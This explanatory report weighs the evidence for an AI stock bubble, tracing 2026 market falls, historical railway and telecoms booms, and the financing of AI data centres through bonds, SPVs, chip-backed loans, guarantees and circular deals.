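In November 2025, OpenAI forecast losses every year through 2028, when it expected an operating loss of $74 billion. A year later, it was falling behind its revenue targets for the fourth quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). A company can miss ambitious targets and still grow fast, but OpenAI needs fast growth to become profitable.

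Investors in Anthropic are also paying for profits far in the future. When the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it was valued at $1.414 trillion. At the S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio of 17.7, a company worth that much would earn about $80 billion a year. Investors usually pay a higher ratio for fast-growing companies, but even at 40 times earnings, Anthropic would need to earn about $35 billion a year.

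### What happens after prices soar

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) found 40 American industries whose share prices had at least doubled in two years, 21 of which then crashed. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance.

They found that Fama was right about average returns. After a steep rise, an industry's shares did about as well as the wider market over the next two years. But the risk of a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40% within two years, grew with the size of the rise. An industry that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years had a 20% chance of crashing. The chance was 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points.

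Average returns stayed normal because some industries kept rising. American health shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65% a year for another three years. The industries that crashed usually rose first, peaking on average six months after they met the researchers' test and gaining 30% in the meantime. An investor who sold when an industry met the test would have missed that gain, and one who bet on a fall could have run out of money before prices fell.

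Booms were more likely to end in a crash when they had features such as rising volatility, accelerating price rises, heavy sales of new shares, and newer companies doing better than older ones. Fast sales growth did not reliably separate the American booms that lasted from those that crashed, which weakens the argument that strong revenue alone makes AI shares safe. The AI boom now has at least one very large sale of new shares, since Anthropic raised $81.34 billion when it floated.

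The 40 cases are not all independent, because four came from the late 1990s technology boom and several others came from the stock market boom that ended in 1929. The researchers adjusted their statistics for this overlap and found similar patterns in other countries. Their percentages apply to industries, not to single companies or the whole market. Crashes are rarer in whole national markets. Goetzmann, a Yale economist, found that markets that had doubled in a year had a 6.9% chance of halving in the next year and a 17.2% chance of halving within five years.

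### Can newspapers detect a bubble?

A much higher estimate made headlines in November 2026. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, put the chance that AI was in a bubble in September at 97%. They used language models to read about 796,000 articles from The Economist, of which about 468,000 discussed financial markets, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The models scored each article for signs of speculation, and the researchers turned the scores into a bubble index, which they compared with 22 past bubbles in ten countries.

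Only one of their three statistical models produced the 97% figure. The other two gave about 40%, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026). The archive also ends in 2013, so the researchers extended the index by more than a decade to reach the AI boom. A range from 40% to 97% is still a warning, but a much less certain one than the headline figure.

A high chance of a bubble also doesn't mean a high chance of a crash soon. On average, the tone of the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). Grotteria and Othen therefore look for moments when journalists are much more worried than usual, and their index identified 74% of past bubble periods this way. Judging the index fully would also require knowing how often it gave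 the same signal when there was no bubble.

Other research suggests that press coverage is a poor guide to when a bubble will burst. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* describes a study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood of American shares since 1980 that soared and then lost at least half their value. In most cases, talk of a bubble had faded by the time the price collapsed. The proportion of articles calling Yahoo a bubble was highest about a year before its shares peaked, and had fallen by about half by the time they crashed. The two studies can both be right, since one covers whole markets and the other single companies, but together they give little reason to use newspapers to predict when a crash will come.

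### Why one answer may not fit every AI company

Wang and Chen argue that it is a mistake to ask whether "AI" as a whole is a bubble. They divide the industry into layers and propose five kinds of evidence for each:

- how much of a company's business really depends on AI
- the gap between its price and an estimate of its fundamental value
- whether its share price is rising at an ever faster rate
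- hype, investor mood and sales of new shares
- whether its revenue can repay its investment

Estimates of fundamental value depend on guesses about profits many years away. Tests for accelerating prices avoid those guesses, but they cannot distinguish a bubble from a price rise justified by accelerating profits, which Nvidia might have. The evidence for a bubble is therefore stronger when several signs appear together, such as a price that keeps rising further above its estimated value while hype is high and revenue is weak.

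The paper describes AI as a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. It considers valuations best supported at leading chip makers, which have large sales and high profit margins, and at the big cloud companies, which have other businesses. It sees more risk in highly valued private AI developers, speculative data centre projects, and small companies that resell access to somebody else's model. This judgement rests mainly on published evidence, because the paper proposes tests rather than reporting a full set of results. These groups are also connected, since chip makers would lose customers if AI developers ran short of money.

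### The case against a bubble, and who makes it

The simplest argument against a bubble is that customers want more computing power than the industry can supply. By October 2026 the price of renting AI capacity was rising. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, companies laid far more cable than anyone needed at the time. Scarcity improves the revenue calculation because owners can charge more and keep renting out older chips that customers would otherwise abandon.

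But a shortage today does not guarantee demand in five years. Wang and Chen point out that customers may order more chips than they need during a shortage, then cancel or reduce their orders once deliveries catch up. Some of the demand also comes from AI developers spending investors' money. If those investors stop funding them, part of the shortage could disappear even if AI remains just as useful.

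Several banks treated the November fall in share prices as temporary. David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management said a fall in technology shares was overdue, and Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank said growth and earnings remained strong (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). Chris Larkin of E*Trade, a broker owned by Morgan Stanley, blamed investors' mood more than the economy. Optimists also often cite Goldman's forecast of rising investment, although it covers companies' spending rather than their earnings.

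These firms have a financial interest in keeping investors confident. Banks collect fees when companies sell shares and bonds, brokers earn money when customers trade, and asset managers charge a percentage of the funds they run. Their arguments may still be right, but this interest is a reason to give more weight to the profit figures they cite, which are public, than to their reassurances.

GMO (2026), an asset manager known for avoiding expensive shares, may also have an interest in its pessimism. It argues that AI is following the pattern of railways, electricity, radio and the internet, in which an obviously important invention led to euphoria, overinvestment and then a severe fall. The finance scholar Owen Lamont's change of mind is more interesting. He had not believed that there was an AI bubble, but by late November he put the chance that American shares were in one at 70%, according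 to CFi.CN.

### The share-price falls of 2026

South Korea's market fell first. Its main share index, the KOSPI, dropped 44% in 40 days from late June and lost about $2.2 trillion. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI, accounted for more than half of the index. Investors feared that large technology companies were earning too little from AI and would soon buy fewer chips.

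Chinese technology shares followed. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell by 40% between July and October. Limits on exports and weak demand both contributed, and several organisations declared that China's AI bubble had burst.

American shares were still rising then and reached a record on 6 October. The first sharp drop came on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won control of Congress. *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) reports that investors feared the new Congress and state governors would slow the building of data centres. During the day Nvidia fell by 9%, and the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren fell by between 13% and 17%. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell to more than 10% below its record, which traders call a correction.

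A week later, on 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by early December, but he remained under scrutiny because some of the company's most advanced chips had ended up in China. He testified before Congress, and Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% on 2 December after lawmakers said his explanations had not convinced them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

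Anthropic went public in the middle of this crisis. Its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, and fell about 9% the next day. That same day, the S&P 500 dropped 3.6% and closed more than 10% below its October record, while the Nasdaq Composite lost the last of its gains for the year. The chip makers Micron, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD each fell roughly 12% to 14%. Lichtenberg lists several worries behind the selling, including slower construction, Huang's departure and higher borrowing costs, which had begun to squeeze weaker AI companies. By 27 November, Nvidia's shares were about 48% below their peak, according to CFi.CN.

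Prices then partly recovered. On 1 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,404, about 7% above its level on 20 November, as AI shares led the market up, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later the report about OpenAI's revenue helped push Nvidia's shares down about 8% and CoreWeave's down 12%. The S&P 500 lost 1.4% that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026), but it was still higher than at the start of the year.

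The falls in Korea and China were as deep as the crashes that Greenwood and colleagues counted, while the fall in the S&P 500 was much smaller. Lichtenberg cites research by E*Trade, which found that only five of the index's 14 corrections since 1983 turned into bear markets, or falls of 20% or more. The Nasdaq went through several corrections in the late 1990s, including in 1997 and 1998, before its collapse began in March 2000. A correction is therefore weak evidence both that a bubble has burst and that the danger has passed.

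AI shares have also recovered from a sharp fall before. In January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or about $600 billion, in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. By that October, Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion. Investors who sold in January because they took the fall as proof of a bubble missed the gains through October.

The reasons for each fall matter more than its size. Stricter rules on data centres would hurt chip companies but could make existing data centres more valuable by keeping capacity scarce. Huang's troubles concern one company and its dealings with China. Neither is evidence that customers will pay too little for AI. OpenAI's missed targets are directly relevant to that question. If several AI developers kept missing their targets while spending continued to rise, the case for a bubble would become much stronger.

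## Why do some investment booms end in banking crises and others not?

When the telecoms and internet boom of the 1990s ended, investors lost trillions of dollars, but the United States had only a mild recession and no bank rescue. Several nineteenth-century railway booms, by contrast, ended in bank failures. Banks were in most danger when they had lent heavily against the assets that fell in price and had funded those loans with money that their own lenders could quickly withdraw. The size of a boom explains little of the difference.

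### Railways: shares, bonds and short-term money

During the British railway mania of the 1840s, railway companies raised money mainly by selling shares. Campbell's *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* describes how investors paid for these shares in instalments over several years. Suppose an investor had paid £5 towards a £50 share. A 10% rise in the share's full value would double their money, while a 10% fall would wipe out the £5 and they would still owe the railway £45. Shareholders could therefore be highly leveraged without borrowing from a bank.

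According to *Revolutionary road*, total British investment rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847, then fell by half, and unemployment doubled. Shareholders took most of the losses. Companies never built about a third of the railway lines that Parliament had authorised, but the rest formed the backbone of England's rail network.

The railways were only part of the reason some banks failed in 1847. According to The Big Picture's *Crisis Chronicles* (2015), a disastrous harvest forced Britain to import food, and paying for it drained gold from the Bank of England. The law limited the notes the Bank could issue according to how much gold it held, so it tightened lending just as the railway bubble was bursting. The panic eased in October, when the government allowed the Bank to exceed that limit. This helped the banking system, but the government did not compensate railway shareholders.

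American railways relied more on bonds. Companies built 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1871, often in remote areas, according to the World Bank (2026). A financial crisis in Europe then led investors to sell their railway bonds, and the market could not absorb them all. Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had agreed to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, could not find enough buyers and closed in September 1873. Other banks then closed too, and the country had no central bank to lend to them. The recession lasted until 1879.

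The British railway boom of the 1860s had more in common with 2008. Promoters attracted money by stealth, through financial innovations. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) compares these innovations with those of the mortgage crisis. Overend Gurney, a London firm that took short-term deposits from banks, had tied up much of the money in long-term ventures, including railways. It failed in May 1866 after the Bank of England refused to rescue it, and its failure set off runs on other banks.

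### Telecoms and vendor financing

American telecoms companies expected internet traffic to keep growing very rapidly. Listed companies raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, and the industry's debts reached about $1 trillion, according to the World Bank.

Telecoms equipment makers provided part of the credit through what is called vendor financing. Suppose a start-up wants $100 million of network equipment but has no cash. The maker lends it the money, and the start-up uses the loan to buy the equipment. The maker can then report $100 million of sales, although no cash has come in from outside. If the start-up fails without repaying, the maker can take back the equipment, but other failed start-ups are selling similar equipment at the same time. Some of today's circular financing works similarly.

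The American company Lucent lent more aggressively than rivals such as Canada's Nortel, according to Tech Monitor. InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* reports that Lucent extended $8.1 billion of credit and was left with billions in unpaid bills when hundreds of internet and telecoms providers went bankrupt. One of its customers, Winstar, missed about $75 million of interest payments in April 2001 and filed for bankruptcy. Winstar also sued Lucent for $10 billion, accusing it of breaking a supply agreement, according to *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (Gregson, 2001).

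Shareholders often could not see these risks. Some equipment makers put the loans in a separate finance arm, while others recorded the deals as current or future revenue. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* said that investors in Cisco, another equipment maker, had not known that 30% of its revenue depended on such financing.

Lucent and Nortel cut back their lending once customers stopped buying or went out of business, according to IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*. Lucent ran short of cash, and its treasurer spent nine months dealing with the shortage, partly by restoring its bank credit lines (Treasury & Risk, 2002). Nortel survived the crash but went bankrupt in 2009.

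The World Bank counts 23 bankruptcies among telecoms companies. The largest was WorldCom, which had hidden its costs through accounting fraud. Its bankruptcy in July 2002 was the biggest in American history at the time, but the company kept its network running while creditors negotiated. Only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use that year. New owners later bought much of the unused cable for far less than it had cost to lay, and used it to carry internet traffic.

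### Why the telecoms crash did not become a banking crisis

The Nasdaq Composite fell by almost 80%, but the accompanying recession was short. The NBER dates the recession from March to November 2001, so it ended before WorldCom failed.

Most of the losses fell on people and companies that could not start a bank run. Shareholders had no claim to repayment, and bondholders, who included pension funds and insurers, usually could not demand it before their bonds matured. Euromoney's *Vendor finance* counts equipment makers, rather than banks, among the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom. An equipment maker that loses money on loans may lay off workers or go bankrupt, but it has no depositors to repay on demand.

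Banks had also lent to telecoms companies, but they held many other loans, and house prices were still rising. The Federal Reserve helped borrowers by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. This was public support for the whole economy rather than a rescue of particular firms. Some economists, however, blame the low rates of the following years for encouraging the housing boom.

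### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

People often judge the danger of the AI boom by comparing its share of GDP with that of earlier booms. Estimates of that share vary because researchers count different things. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, use American construction figures and assume that a data centre's equipment costs three times as much as its building. Their paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts data centre construction, networking equipment and the part of computer spending that is above its earlier trend.

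*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) instead adds up all capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. This includes spending abroad and on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that company totals can also be too low, because they may miss data centres the companies lease.

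The table's only figure for interstate highways comes from *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz with no explanation of its method.

| Boom in the United States | Share of GDP | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1860s | About 2% | World Bank | Spending on railways |
| Railways, 1870 | 6.0% | Tunguz | Not explained |
| Interstate highways, 1964 | 2.0% | Tunguz | Not explained |
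| Telecoms, 2000 | 1.2% | Tunguz | Not explained |
| Telecoms, late-1990s peak | About 1.5% | Wachter and Wachter | Telecoms investment |
| AI, mid-2025 | About 1% | Aldasoro and colleagues | Data centres, their equipment and factories for IT products |
| AI, early 2026 | About 0.8% | Juniewicz | Data centres, networking and above-trend computer spending |
| AI, 2025 | 1.2% | Wachter and Wachter | Five companies' worldwide capital spending |
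| AI, 2026 forecast | 2.4% | Wachter and Wachter | The same |

On the widest measure, AI investment in 2026 is well above the telecoms peak. Whether it matches the railways depends on which railway figure is right. The highway figure is probably too high for the interstates alone, because total federal highway spending in the mid-1960s was well under 1% of GDP. Apricitas Economics considers the AI boom already far larger than the interstate programme at its peak.

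A large boom does not necessarily end in a banking crisis. By Aldasoro and colleagues' measure, Japan's 1980s commercial property boom and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large as the AI boom, relative to GDP. Japanese banks had lent heavily against property, and the government eventually had to rescue some of them. Australian mining companies paid for much of their investment from profits and foreign capital, and the country had neither a banking crisis nor a recession when the boom ended.

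Investors do not always lose money either. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, the British railway boom of the 1830s was profitable for investors, although relative to GDP it was about as large as $2 trillion of investment would have been in the United States in 2010.

Investment booms end in recessions more often than in banking crises. The canal boom of the 1830s, the railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom all ended in recession, according to BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). The dot-com boom was fairly small, but growth slowed more sharply after it than after any of the other booms that Aldasoro and colleagues compared.

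### What happened after bubbles in 17 countries

A few famous cases cannot show how much borrowing matters in general. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, therefore collected share prices, house prices and bank lending for 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2013. They counted an episode as a bubble if it met two conditions:

- the price, adjusted for inflation, rose unusually far above its long-run trend (by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varied in that country)
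- at some point in the episode, the price was about to fall by more than 15% over three years

The second condition excludes booms in which prices stayed high, so the test works only in hindsight.

Since the Second World War, recessions that followed bubbles in both housing and shares have been much more likely to involve a financial crisis than those that followed a share bubble alone. A financial crisis occurred in 11 of the 18 recessions (61%) that followed both kinds of bubble, seven of the 37 (19%) that followed only a share bubble, and two of the 26 (8%) that followed neither.

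The researchers then followed GDP per person for five years after each recession began. For each year h, their method estimates

100 × (log yₜ₊ₕ − log yₜ) = μₕ + γₕB + other factors

where yₜ is GDP per person at the start of the recession and B equals 1 if a particular kind of bubble came before it. The term μₕ is the usual path of recession and recovery, and γₕ is the extra gain or loss after a bubble. They estimated γₕ separately for share and housing bubbles, and for periods when bank lending had grown faster or slower than the country's average.

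In a simple estimate that doesn't account for other factors, GDP per person was 6.1% above its starting level five years after a recession with no preceding bubble. It was 2.5% above that level when the recession followed a share bubble with fast credit growth, and 1.9% below it when the recession followed a housing bubble with fast credit growth.

The next table shows how much lower GDP per person was after five years than in similar recessions with no bubble before them. The figures come from the fuller version of the analysis, which allows for differences in credit growth, inflation, interest rates and other conditions.

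| Bubble before the recession | Shortfall, 1870–2013 | Shortfall, 1948–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, slow credit growth | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Shares, fast credit growth | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Housing, slow credit growth | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Housing, fast credit growth | 8.5 points | 7.5 points |

Fast credit growth made the outcome worse in every row, but the type of asset mattered at least as much. For share bubbles since 1948, the five-year shortfalls are too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Faster lending measurably raised the chance of a financial crisis when there was a housing bubble, but not after a post-war share bubble alone. The broad pattern held when the researchers left out the interwar years or those after 2006.

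These results are less informative about a boom financed outside the banks. The credit measure covers bank loans to businesses and households, but not bonds or suppliers' loans to their customers. The share prices are national indices, so a bubble in one industry may not count. A boom financed by bonds and supplier loans could therefore look like a share bubble with slow credit growth, even if companies had borrowed heavily.

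### Debt, lenders, funding and the life of the assets

The total amount of debt alone is a poor warning sign of a banking crisis. The amount matters because somebody has to absorb the loss when borrowers cannot repay, but the telecoms industry owed about $1 trillion without causing a banking crisis.

The same loss can do different damage depending on who made the loan. If a pension fund with $100 billion of assets loses $10 billion, its members lose 10% of their savings in the fund. A bank of the same size with $5 billion of capital would become insolvent after that loss, and might also stop lending to businesses that had nothing to do with the boom.

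Short-term funding leaves a lender little time to recover. Overend Gurney had to repay its depositors long before its investments could pay off, and Bear Stearns had the same problem with overnight loans in 2008.

How much a lender can recover after a default depends on how long the asset lasts. Suppose a lender makes an $80 million loan against a $100 million asset, and the borrower repays $8 million of principal a year. After three years, the borrower defaults, still owing $56 million. If the asset lasts 30 years and loses value evenly, it is worth $90 million, and the lender can recover everything. If it lasts only five years, it is worth $40 million, and the lender loses $16 million. If the end of the boom also halves the price of both assets, the lender loses $11 million on the 30-year asset and $36 million on the five-year one.

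Specialised assets are riskier still, because the likely buyers are often in financial trouble too. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS paper, models companies competing to dominate a market. In the model, forced sales of specialised equipment cause losses that grow with the companies' debt. Durable assets can sit unused until demand returns, as much of the fibre-optic cable did, but the companies that paid for them may go bankrupt first.

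## How is the AI build-out financed, and who holds the debt?

AI companies finance data centres partly with long-term bonds, which investors cannot redeem early in a panic, and partly with loans against chips that may lose most of their value within a few years. Large technology companies with strong credit have issued most of the debt that trades in public markets. They have also signed leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that help weaker companies borrow. If AI earns less than expected, the terms of those agreements will determine how much of the loss reaches the lenders.

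### Who borrows, and against what

Hyperscalers usually borrow by selling ordinary bonds, which are a claim on the whole company. If Alphabet's new data centres stood empty, it would still owe its bondholders in full, and it could pay them from its advertising revenue. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will sell between $228 billion and $296 billion of bonds in 2026.

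Other lenders depend on a particular building, tenant or batch of chips for repayment. Many of them lend to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns one asset and borrows against it. If the SPV fails, its lenders can take the asset, but they normally have no claim on the company that set up the SPV unless that company has given a guarantee.

| Type of debt | Who borrows | What lenders can claim | Who loses first |
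|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bond | The hyperscaler | A share of the whole company's resources | The hyperscaler's shareholders |
| Construction loan | A data centre developer | The building and the tenant's future rent | The developer's owners |
| SPV bond | The SPV | The SPV's data centre, its rent and any guarantee | The SPV's owners |
| Chip-backed loan | A neocloud, often through a subsidiary | The chips and the customer's contract | The neocloud's shareholders |
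| Tranched data centre debt | An SPV that owns one or more finished buildings | The buildings and their rent | The SPV's owners, then the lowest tranche |

Tranches work here much as they did for mortgages, except that a group of data centres may have only a handful of tenants. For example, an SPV might finance buildings worth $1 billion with $500 million of senior debt, $150 million of middle-ranking debt, $100 million of junior debt and $250 million from its owners. If a large tenant leaves and the buildings sell for only $600 million, the owners and junior lenders lose everything, the middle-ranking lenders lose a third of their money, and the senior lenders lose nothing.

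### Promises that let other companies borrow

Few lenders would give a developer billions of dollars to build a data centre with no tenant. If a hyperscaler has signed a long lease, the lender can count on rent from a company with strong credit. The tenant often signs years before the building is ready. Under American accounting rules, the tenant adds the lease to its balance sheet only when it can use the building. Until then, it discloses the commitment in the notes to its accounts.

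A take-or-pay contract gives a supplier similar security. The buyer pays for a minimum quantity of computing power, electricity or chips, even if it uses less. If an AI developer promises a neocloud $2 billion a year for five years and then needs only half the capacity, it still owes the full $2 billion a year. The neocloud can borrow against this income to buy the chips. But the income depends on the buyer's ability to pay. A bankrupt buyer can usually reject the contract, which leaves the supplier competing with other creditors for the remaining money.

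A residual value guarantee protects a lender or owner against a fall in an asset's price. The guarantor promises to pay the difference if the asset is worth less than an agreed sum at the end of a lease or loan. It may never have to pay, but it risks having to do so during a slump, when many data centres or chips lose value together.

Some large companies also guarantee other companies' rent. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, describes Google's guarantee for leases on data centres that Anthropic will use in Kentucky, and argues that such a guarantee can also give the guarantor rights to the computing capacity. Google could then use the buildings if Anthropic could not pay, but it might acquire them just when demand for computing was weak.

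### How Meta financed its Louisiana data centre

The largest deal of this kind in 2025 combined a lease, an SPV and a residual value guarantee. In October, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build and own Hyperion, a data centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The companies estimated that the buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion. Meta pays for the chips separately.

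The cash moves in four steps:

1. Beignet Investor, an SPV that holds Blue Owl's side of the venture, sold about $27 billion of bonds. They pay 6.58% interest and mature in 2049. The bond manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion of them, and Blue Owl's funds added a few billion dollars of their own.
2. The money goes to the joint venture to pay for construction. Meta had contributed the land and some unfinished buildings, and it received about $3 billion from the venture at the start.
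3. Meta manages the construction, then rents the whole campus from 2029. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta has options to extend it.
4. The venture uses the rent to pay its owners, and Beignet uses its share to pay the bondholders.

The debt lasts much longer than the first lease. If Beignet repaid $27.3 billion in equal instalments over the 20 years from 2029, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year, including interest. After four years, when the first lease ends and Meta could leave, Beignet would still owe about $24.2 billion.

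Bondholders accepted this because Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends the lease and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta must pay the venture in cash, up to a limit. The next table shows what could happen if Meta left in 2033. It simplifies the contracts by assuming that the guaranteed value equals the remaining debt, that the payment stays below the limit and that all money from a sale goes to bondholders first.

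| Value of the campus in 2033 | Payment by Meta | Loss to bondholders | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $5.8 billion |
| $15 billion | $9.2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $19.2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

So leaving early would be cheap for Meta only if someone else wanted the campus. If AI demand had collapsed, the building would probably be worth little and Meta would owe the most. The bondholders would lose money in 2033 only if Meta could not pay or the shortfall exceeded the guarantee's limit.

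The bondholders are less safe in the last four years, because the guarantee expires in 2045 and the bonds mature in 2049. On the same repayment schedule, Beignet would still owe about $8.5 billion when the guarantee expires. If Meta then left and the campus was worth $5 billion, the bondholders would lose about $3.5 billion.

Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name, and it sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds later the same month. But the joint venture gave it more freedom to leave and kept the Beignet debt off its balance sheet. Meta's accounting relies on the judgement that it does not control the venture, as the rules define control, and that it need not treat every possible lease extension as a commitment. This may comply with the rules, but it makes Meta's reported debt a poor guide to its risk. For the first 16 years, Meta bears most of the risk that nobody else will want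 the campus.

### Loans against chips

Newer chips can make older ones much less valuable within two or three years, so lenders to neoclouds ask for fast repayment and a claim on the customer's contract as well as the chips. CoreWeave helped establish this kind of lending in 2023, when it borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone.

Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan. It repays $16 million of the loan each year. The lender expects the chips to lose $20 million of value a year, but a better chip comes out and the neocloud's chips instead lose 40% of their remaining value each year.

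| End of year | Loan outstanding | Expected value of chips | Actual value of chips | Shortfall if the borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 million | $80 million | $60 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $48 million | $60 million | $36 million | $12 million |
| 3 | $32 million | $40 million | $21.6 million | $10.4 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $20 million | $13 million | $3 million |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing | $7.8 million | Nothing |

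The shortfall does no harm while the customer keeps paying, because the neocloud repays the loan from the rent. If the customer stops paying at the end of the second year, the lender can sell the chips for $36 million and loses the other $12 million it is owed. The neocloud has already lost the $20 million it put in.

A guarantee from the chip maker can shift some of this loss from the lender to the maker. If the maker has promised that the chips will be worth at least $45 million after two years, it pays $9 million and the lender loses only $3 million. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's finding that chip makers often give such guarantees to help AI companies buy their products. The guarantee helps the maker sell chips today, but the maker has to pay when its chips are losing value, which is also when new ones may be hard to sell.

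The current shortage of computing power protects these lenders by keeping older chips valuable, but it may end before the borrowers have repaid.

### Circular financing between Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia's deal with OpenAI is the best-known example of circular financing. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paid in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The letter was not binding, but many commentators included the full $100 billion in their totals.

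Nvidia's investment in OpenAI did not reach the $100 billion originally planned. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, including $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said soon afterwards that the full $100 billion investment would probably not happen.

Other deals also range from completed purchases to promises with conditions.

| Deal | What the companies announced | How firm it was |
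|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Investment of up to $100 billion | Not binding; a $30 billion commitment followed instead |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave, September 2025 | Nvidia to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion | Binding until 2032, but Nvidia pays only for unsold capacity |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI to use six gigawatts of AMD chips and receive up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it buys chips and AMD meets share-price targets |
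| Nvidia and CoreWeave, January 2026 | Nvidia to buy $2 billion of CoreWeave shares | Completed |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | Investment of $50 billion | $15 billion at first; the other $35 billion depended on conditions |

Part of a chipmaker's investment in an AI company can come back to the chipmaker as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which spends the money on computing power from a cloud company. The cloud company uses $6 billion of it to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then owns a stake in OpenAI and reports $6 billion of sales, although no AI user has paid anything.

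Defenders of these deals can point out that Nvidia mostly buys shares, whereas Lucent lent money to its telecoms customers. Nvidia's money therefore makes OpenAI less likely to default. The sums are also small compared with Nvidia's sales. Its entire $30 billion commitment to OpenAI equals about 40% of Nvidia's reported data centre revenue for one quarter of 2026, so most of Nvidia's sales must have been paid for with other money.

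The remaining objection is that risk is concentrated. Nvidia may own shares in a company, guarantee the chips that secure its loans and depend on it for future orders, so that company's failure could hurt Nvidia in all three ways. 樊 reports a similar finding from the Federal Reserve, that chip makers and hyperscalers may lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

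### The Federal Reserve's count

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its latest *Financial Stability Report*, with a new section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". None of the five previous editions had such a section, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The Fed found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times the total for the whole of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt issued by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment grade covers the safer ratings, from AAA down to BBB-. Anything lower is "junk", or high-yield, debt.)

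| What the Fed measured | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing, by October 2026 | More than $680 billion |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | More than $1.1 trillion |
| Leases that seven companies have signed but not begun | More than $1 trillion |
| The same companies' take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | More than $2 trillion |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the debt on their balance sheets was expected to exceed $800 billion by year-end. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that this debt had already passed that level by mid-2026. Adding it to the $1.1 trillion in the table would count many of the same bonds twice.

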